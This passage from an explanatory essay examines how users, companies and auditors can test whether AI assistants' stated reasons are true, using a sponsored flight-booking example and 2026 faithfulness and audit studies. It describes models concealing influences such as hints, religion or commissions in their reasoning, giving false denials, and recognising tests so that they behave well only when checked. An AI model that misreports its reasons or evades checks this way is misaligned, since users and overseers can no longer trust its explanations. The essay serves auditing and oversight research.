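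Matching choices to stages is also questionable, because Kohlberg's scheme classifies the reasons people give, and someone can defend either side of a dilemma with reasons from any stage. The finding that the language stays the same across dilemmas is more useful for value reports. If a model appeals to human dignity in every dilemma, a reader can't tell from that appeal what decided a particular one.

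### What 2026 models leave out of their reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this does not solve the problem because the text omits some of what the model computes. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly put a triangle's longest side at 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without mentioning the correction. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that even meaningless text can improve a model's accuracy. When the numbers from 1 to 100 preceded Gemini 3 Flash's answers, its accuracy on one task rose from 51.0% to 61.7%, so some useful computation happened without appearing in words.

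*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the broadest recent measurements of omission. It covers thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several versions of Gemini. Human researchers designed most of the tests, and an automated research system from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran them. The models answered multiple-choice questions containing one of six hints, such as a user's opinion or leaked grading code. If a model switched to the hinted answer, a judge model checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it.

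Anthropic had stopped using such tests, saying its newer models no longer followed hints. The post found that all ten Claude models tested still followed them, though less often than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 was fairly open about the hints it followed. The newer GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most of the thirty models but rarely mentioned them.

All thirty models acknowledged the hint less often when it was correct than when it was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap has an innocent explanation, since a model may sometimes find the correct answer without the hint. But when the researchers excluded questions that a model could solve on a second try, a gap of 19 points remained. Good arguments support a correct answer, so the reasoning can look complete without mentioning the hint. Similarly, if a commission favours a flight that also suits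 the traveller fairly well, the assistant could cite good reasons for choosing it and might be less likely to tell her about the commission.

The rates are uncertain. The newest models reveal only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned. This doesn't matter to users, who see the same summary, but it affects comparisons with older models. The rates also depend on the judge. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 noted that the question's metadata gave the answer as B and wrote "so I should align with that". One judge counted this as relying on the hint, while a newer one decided that the model would have chosen B anyway. With the newer judge, R1 appeared to acknowledge hints far more often than the earlier rate of about 39%.

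Hints in exam questions are an artificial influence, but *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for influences that arise in ordinary decisions. Its loan example is very close to a model misreporting which value drove its decision. When Claude Sonnet 4 assessed loan applications, the applicant's religion affected its decisions, but it never cited religion in its reasoning. In two applications with the same ratio of debt to income, it called the ratio an insurmountable concern in one and said that good credit outweighed it in the other. A reader who saw only one of the applications would be satisfied with either explanation.

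Making models more capable does not seem to solve the problem by itself. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models.

### A model that cannot report and one that does not

A model may misreport its values because the process that produces the report has no access to what drove the choice. This seems to be true of the small Qwen3 models in the Macbeth experiment. They chose well but reported their decision weights inaccurately, and nothing in their training encouraged them to hide those weights.

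In other cases, the information is present but does not reach the answer. The early version of the large Qwen3 model reported its weights poorly when it had to answer immediately, but much better when Atkinson and colleagues let it reason first. It may have inferred the weights by imagining choices, but that would still require it to have the preferences. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examined models' internals and found that, before a model begins to answer, it processes information about its own state and regulates whether that information appears in a report. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered models' internal activity and asked the models which layer was affected. The models declined to say in 967 of 1,184 trials. The paper treats this as a refusal, since declining to answer does not show that a model lacks the information.

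Training a model to report accurately does not always show why its earlier reports were wrong. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing a hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, when the true share was about half. After training, it was usually right. The training may have taught it to detect the hint's effect, or only to report an effect it could already detect.

A user has much less evidence than these researchers. An assistant might say "I chose this one because you care about price" whether it did choose on price, cannot tell what drove its choice, or is concealing a commission. Telling these cases apart takes evidence from outside the conversation, such as what the assistant books when the fare changes.

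## Testing a value report by changing the case

A user can check an assistant's stated reason with a counterfactual test. Suppose an assistant has booked flight A "because you care about emissions". The user can lower A's emissions score from 7 to 1, keep everything else the same, and ask the assistant to choose again.

The table applies this test to three of the assistants from the flight example. The weights are for price, time and emissions, in that order.

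| What decided the original booking | A's lead before the cut | A's lead after the cut | New booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.2 | A |
| Emissions (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 1.4 | −2.2 | B |
| Hidden commission worth 2 points (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.2 | −1.0 | B |

The first assistant still books A, which is evidence against its stated reason. The second switches to B, as expected if emissions drove its choice. But the assistant with the hidden commission also switches, so it passes as one that cares about emissions. The commission had only narrowly tipped the choice to A, and a worse emissions score was enough to reverse it. A switch shows that a value counted, but something else may also have helped decide the booking. A larger commission would be easier to detect. If it were worth 4 points, A would still win by 1.0 after the cut to its emissions score, and the user would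 see that emissions had not decided the booking.

She would have to change the airline to expose the smaller commission. Suppose the sponsor now operates the flight with B's scores, and a rival operates the one with A's. An assistant that considers only price, time and emissions will book the flight with the same scores as before. The assistant with the commission will book the sponsor's flight, now the one with B's scores, by a margin of 3.8 points. She would run this test only if she suspected that the airline mattered, though with a sponsorship label she would at least know to check it.

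The size of the change also matters. Setting A's emissions score to 4, the same as B's, has the same effect as giving emissions no weight, which exactly matches the definition of a driving value. Cutting the score to 1 turns emissions into a reason against A. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, price drove the original booking and emissions did not, yet a cut to 1 makes the assistant switch to B, which then scores 0.4 higher. Smaller changes avoid this error, but they can leave the two flights so close that ordinary variation in a model's answers hides the result.

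### What three tests are worth

Because of that variation, a single test proves little. As an invented example, suppose that changing the named value causes a switch in 80% of tests when it was a driving value and in 10% when it was not. The chance of no switch is then 20% if the report is true and 90% if it is false, so a test without a switch is 4.5 times as likely if the report is false. Three such tests in a row are 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 91, times as likely. After seeing them, a user who began 90% sure that the report was true should be about 9% sure.

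A switch is 8 to 1 evidence for the report, but one switch and two tests without a switch are together about 2.5 to 1 evidence against it. Multiplying the odds is valid only if the tests are independent. Sending the same altered flights three times would mostly repeat one test, so she should vary the routes and fares.

The assumption about false reports does not hold in the commission case. The assistant there gives emissions some weight and its choice was close, so it may switch about as often as an honest one would. If so, each result is about equally likely whether or not the report is true, and further tests of emissions will not reveal the commission.

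Testing also takes work. The user can't change a real airline's emissions, so she has to invent flights and make sure the assistant doesn't book one. She should start a new conversation for each test, because a model that can see its earlier answer may stick to it. Mayne and colleagues consider a fresh context essential for this reason. Running three tests for each of three values takes nine conversations, which is a lot to ask of someone who delegated the booking to save time. The results may apply to later bookings, but only until the company changes the model or the commission.

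A company could run the tests itself before showing an explanation. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tried this with alerts about possible money laundering. The system had to say what change in the evidence would reverse its decision. The proposed changes worked 41% of the time without counterfactual checks and 58% of the time with them. The checks also made the system better at revising its explanation when the researchers removed an important piece of evidence. Even with the checks, about four in ten of the proposed changes failed, so an investigator would still need to test them.

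An assistant that recognises tests could spoil them by following the user's values only when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose its report is false, but it recognises half of the tests and behaves in those as if the report were true. It would then switch 45% of the time, which is half of 80% plus half of 10%. A switch would favour the report by less than 2 to 1, instead of 8 to 1. The chance of seeing no switch in three tests would fall from 73% to 17%, so the user would seldom get this strong evidence against the report.

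Researchers already study whether models recognise tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on how to study models' internal workings, cites Anthropic's research on this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model might easily recognise that a request about two invented flights, one of them suddenly far more polluting than before, is a test.

### Pushing a choice in both directions

Moving the sponsor from one flight to the other tests an influence in both directions. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) used this design on models from five families. In one task, the model chose which of two groups to save, for example five young people or six old ones. It chose once with no added text, once with a cue favouring the first group, and once with the same cue favouring the second. Most cues were single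 sentences, such as a claim that people in a survey had preferred one group.

The researchers also used BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday dilemmas. In the dilemmas, the cues favoured a value instead of a group.

| Task | Average shift from a cue | Change when repeated without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to save | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
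| Everyday dilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

The cues clearly made a difference, because they shifted the models' choices by more than the chance variation shown in the last column. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 picked one age group 47% of the time without a cue. Adding that "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour one side changed this to 2% or 95%, depending on the side. Testing both directions also revealed biases that a single test would have missed. In the first two tasks, the models were easier to push one way than the other in roughly 40% of the many conditions where they had seemed neutral.

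Some cues backfired, moving the model away from the option they favoured. Backfires made up 17.7% of the statistically significant effects in the first task and 10.5% in the second, but almost none in the dilemmas. Blandfort and colleagues then asked two of the models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, whether anything in the request was meant to influence them and whether it had. In 78% of the backfire trials, the model correctly identified the cue but denied it had affected the choice.

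That figure comes mostly from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek backfired much less often, and in 92% of the trials where it did, its reports said that the cue had pushed it the other way. Some of GPT-5.2's denials may also be true of the individual answer. Suppose 50% of answers save the old, and adding a sentence in their favour lowers that to 30%. Up to 50 of every 70 answers that now save the young might have done so without the sentence. But if nearly every answer comes with a denial, some of the denials must be false, because the sentence did change the total. An auditor can therefore show that some of a model's reports are wrong without knowing which ones.

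*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) adds that nine models followed nudges towards wrong moral judgements about as readily as towards right ones, but were more selective on factual questions. Both audits forced models to choose between two options, which may exaggerate how easily they change their answers in ordinary use, and neither tested a working assistant. Some models in the study by Blandfort and colleagues also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, though the researchers treat this as a minor influence.

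The design would suit a sponsored assistant well. An auditor could attach the commission to A, then to B, then to neither, and compare the bookings and the stated reasons. If the booking changed with the commission while the assistant always credited the traveller's values, the auditor would have caught the misreport. The test requires access to the company's instructions to the model, which users don't normally have. The company could run it, as could a regulator or an auditor with the company's cooperation.

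### Recovering weights from many decisions

An auditor can avoid artificial tests by studying decisions that an assistant has already made. Fares and schedules vary from one booking to the next, so with enough bookings a statistical model can estimate how much each factor affected the choices. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to how people and AI models divide up a day.

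They used survey data on 4,307 Americans and sorted the 1,440 minutes of each person's day into work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. In their formula, each activity has a weight that depends on the person's age, income, race and other characteristics. Its share of the day is

share of the day = the activity's weight ÷ the sum of all four weights.

If work has a weight of 3 and the four weights add up to 12, the formula predicts six hours of work, a quarter of the day. The researchers searched for the values whose predictions came closest to the recorded days. They then asked five language models to plan a day for people with the same characteristics, and estimated the values behind those plans in the same way.

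Claude 3.7's estimates were closest to those for people, with an average gap of 0.094, and Qwen-2.5's were furthest away, at 0.189. Some models got the direction of an effect wrong. Being Black raised the estimate for leisure by 0.164 in the survey but lowered it by 0.119 in DeepSeek-V3's plans. Comparing only total hours could miss such a difference if other errors cancelled it out.

There is reason to be cautious about the exact numbers. Qi and colleagues set the weight of "other activities" to zero as a reference point. Their printed formula would then leave no time for these activities, although people spent an average of 349 minutes a day on them. The weights describe how personal characteristics relate to time use, not what anyone values. The study also didn't ask the models for their reasons. To check value reports, an auditor would have to compare the recovered weights with the reported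 ones, as Plunkett and colleagues did when they tested whether models can report their own decision weights.

Weights from many decisions describe an assistant's habits, so they can't show what drove one booking. The method can also mislead if the auditor leaves out a factor. If the sponsor's flights are usually cheap, an analysis that omits the commission could attribute some of the commission's effect to price, and so seem to confirm the misreport.

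A technique from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* could help find the missing factor. The researchers gave a model's explanation to five other models, which tried to predict the first model's answer to a changed case. They called an explanation highly misleading if all five predicted wrongly. For each feature, they compared how often this happened when the feature changed and when it stayed the same. If explanations of flight bookings misled readers mainly when the airline changed, the auditor would have reason to look for a commission.

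A single traveller rarely has enough data for this analysis. Plunkett and colleagues used at least 50 choices to estimate each set of weights, and someone who books one flight a month would need more than four years to make 50. The company has records of far more bookings, so it could do the analysis much sooner or give the records to an outside auditor.

### Earlier audits of "why am I seeing this?"

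Researchers have previously audited a company's stated reasons without its help. In 2014, Facebook introduced a button that tells users why they are seeing an advert. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested its explanations in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018) by buying adverts aimed at volunteers who had installed a browser extension that collected the explanations. Because the researchers had chosen the target audience, they knew what a complete explanation should contain.

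In 79 of their campaigns, a person needed two or three particular attributes to qualify for the advert. Each attribute would therefore pass a counterfactual test, since someone without it would not have qualified. Facebook's explanations never listed more than one. When a campaign used two attributes of the same type, such as two interests, all 52 explanations the researchers collected gave the more common one. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that almost everyone shares, such as using Facebook on a phone. The user would then see an explanation that was true but almost uninformative.

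The explanations could also suggest reasons that played no part. The researchers specified no location in 65 campaigns, but every explanation said the advertiser might want to reach people where the user was. Andreou and colleagues did not think Facebook was misleading people on purpose.

The explanations covered only the advertiser's choice of audience. Facebook also held an auction to decide which advert each person saw, but the explanations left out the role of money in the result, as the flight assistant does when it doesn't mention its commission. According to *Why am I Still Seeing This* (2024), Facebook added a section in 2023 on how a user's own activity had influenced the adverts they saw. The machine learning models that generate this section are similar to those that help deliver the adverts, but similar models don't necessarily produce the same reasons.

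TikTok explains why it recommends videos. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested these explanations using automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled. One account had never posted a comment, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. These explanations were false, because comments that were never posted can't have influenced the recommendations. But if the account had commented on similar videos, the explanation would have looked right whether or not the comments had influenced TikTok's choice.

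A real user who never comments could have caught this error herself, but she could not have measured how common it was. Outside researchers can measure that, and they could test a shopping assistant the same way by creating accounts with known preferences and, if the company sells sponsored listings, buying some. They would need to repeat the tests, because *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier results were hard to reproduce and soon went out of date. It also warns that automated accounts often don't behave like real people.

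### Stating the reason before acting

All of these checks happen after the assistant has decided. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, propose that an AI agent should also be able to explain itself before it acts, so that the user can step in. Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, such as brokers. Desai and Riedl use it as a list of harms that developers should prevent, and do not want courts to treat software as a human agent.

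They point out that developers usually train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and that these aims don't cover conflicts of interest between the user and the company. They would add loyalty and disclosure of whether the agent is acting on the user's behalf. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another seller offers an identical model for $300. It chose the first seller because that seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, which matches values the agent learned in training. The user sees a purchase within her budget and has no reason to suspect that anything but price and features mattered.

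An explanation before the purchase would help her if it mentioned the seller's commitment. But the agent could instead say, "I'm buying this one because it has every feature you asked for and is within your budget." That would be true but would leave out the reason she is paying an extra $50. Giving the explanation earlier lets the user stop the purchase, but does not help her recognise a misreport.

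The explanation would be more useful if the assistant had to give its rule before it saw the options. Suppose it tells the traveller who hates long journeys that it will use weights of 0.2 for price, 0.6 for time and 0.2 for emissions. When the two flights appear, anyone can calculate that B should win by 1.8, so booking A would break the stated rule. An assistant that explains itself only after seeing the flights can choose weights that favour the sponsor's flight, such as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which would make A win by 0.6. A company that knows its sponsor sells cheap, slow flights could still favour those flights by having the assistant commit to a low weight for time, but the user would see that weight and could object to it.

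Stating the rule first might also make the report more accurate. Shkolnikov found that a model's later preferences followed a choice already recorded in the conversation, and a model might follow a recorded rule in the same way. Shkolnikov did not test rules, so this is a guess.

This is the easiest check for a user to run, because she only has to ask for the rule and compare the booking with it. But she needs to see the other flights and their true details, so she can't make the comparison if the assistant hides B.

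### Reading the model's internal activity

Developers can also look inside the model for signs of what influenced it, without relying on what it says. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal activity into text that people can read. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that investigations of a model's unwanted behaviour often depend on "what contextual factors drove its decisions". A value report is supposed to answer a similar question.

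The need for such tools is growing because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many AI monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

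Even a reliable monitor might not reveal which value drove a decision. Suppose it shows that the assistant was processing information about the commission when it booked flight A. The assistant may still have ignored the commission, as an honest one should. To find out, researchers would have to run another counterfactual test, suppressing that information inside the model and checking whether it then booked flight B. A translation tool's text is also the output of a trained model, so it needs checking too.

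Only someone with access to the model's internal workings can use these methods. For a commercial assistant, that normally means the developer or an auditor it lets in. Outside researchers can study models that anyone can download, but to reproduce a particular booking they would also need the company's instructions to the model. A traveller would have to rely on the developer's account of what the monitor found.
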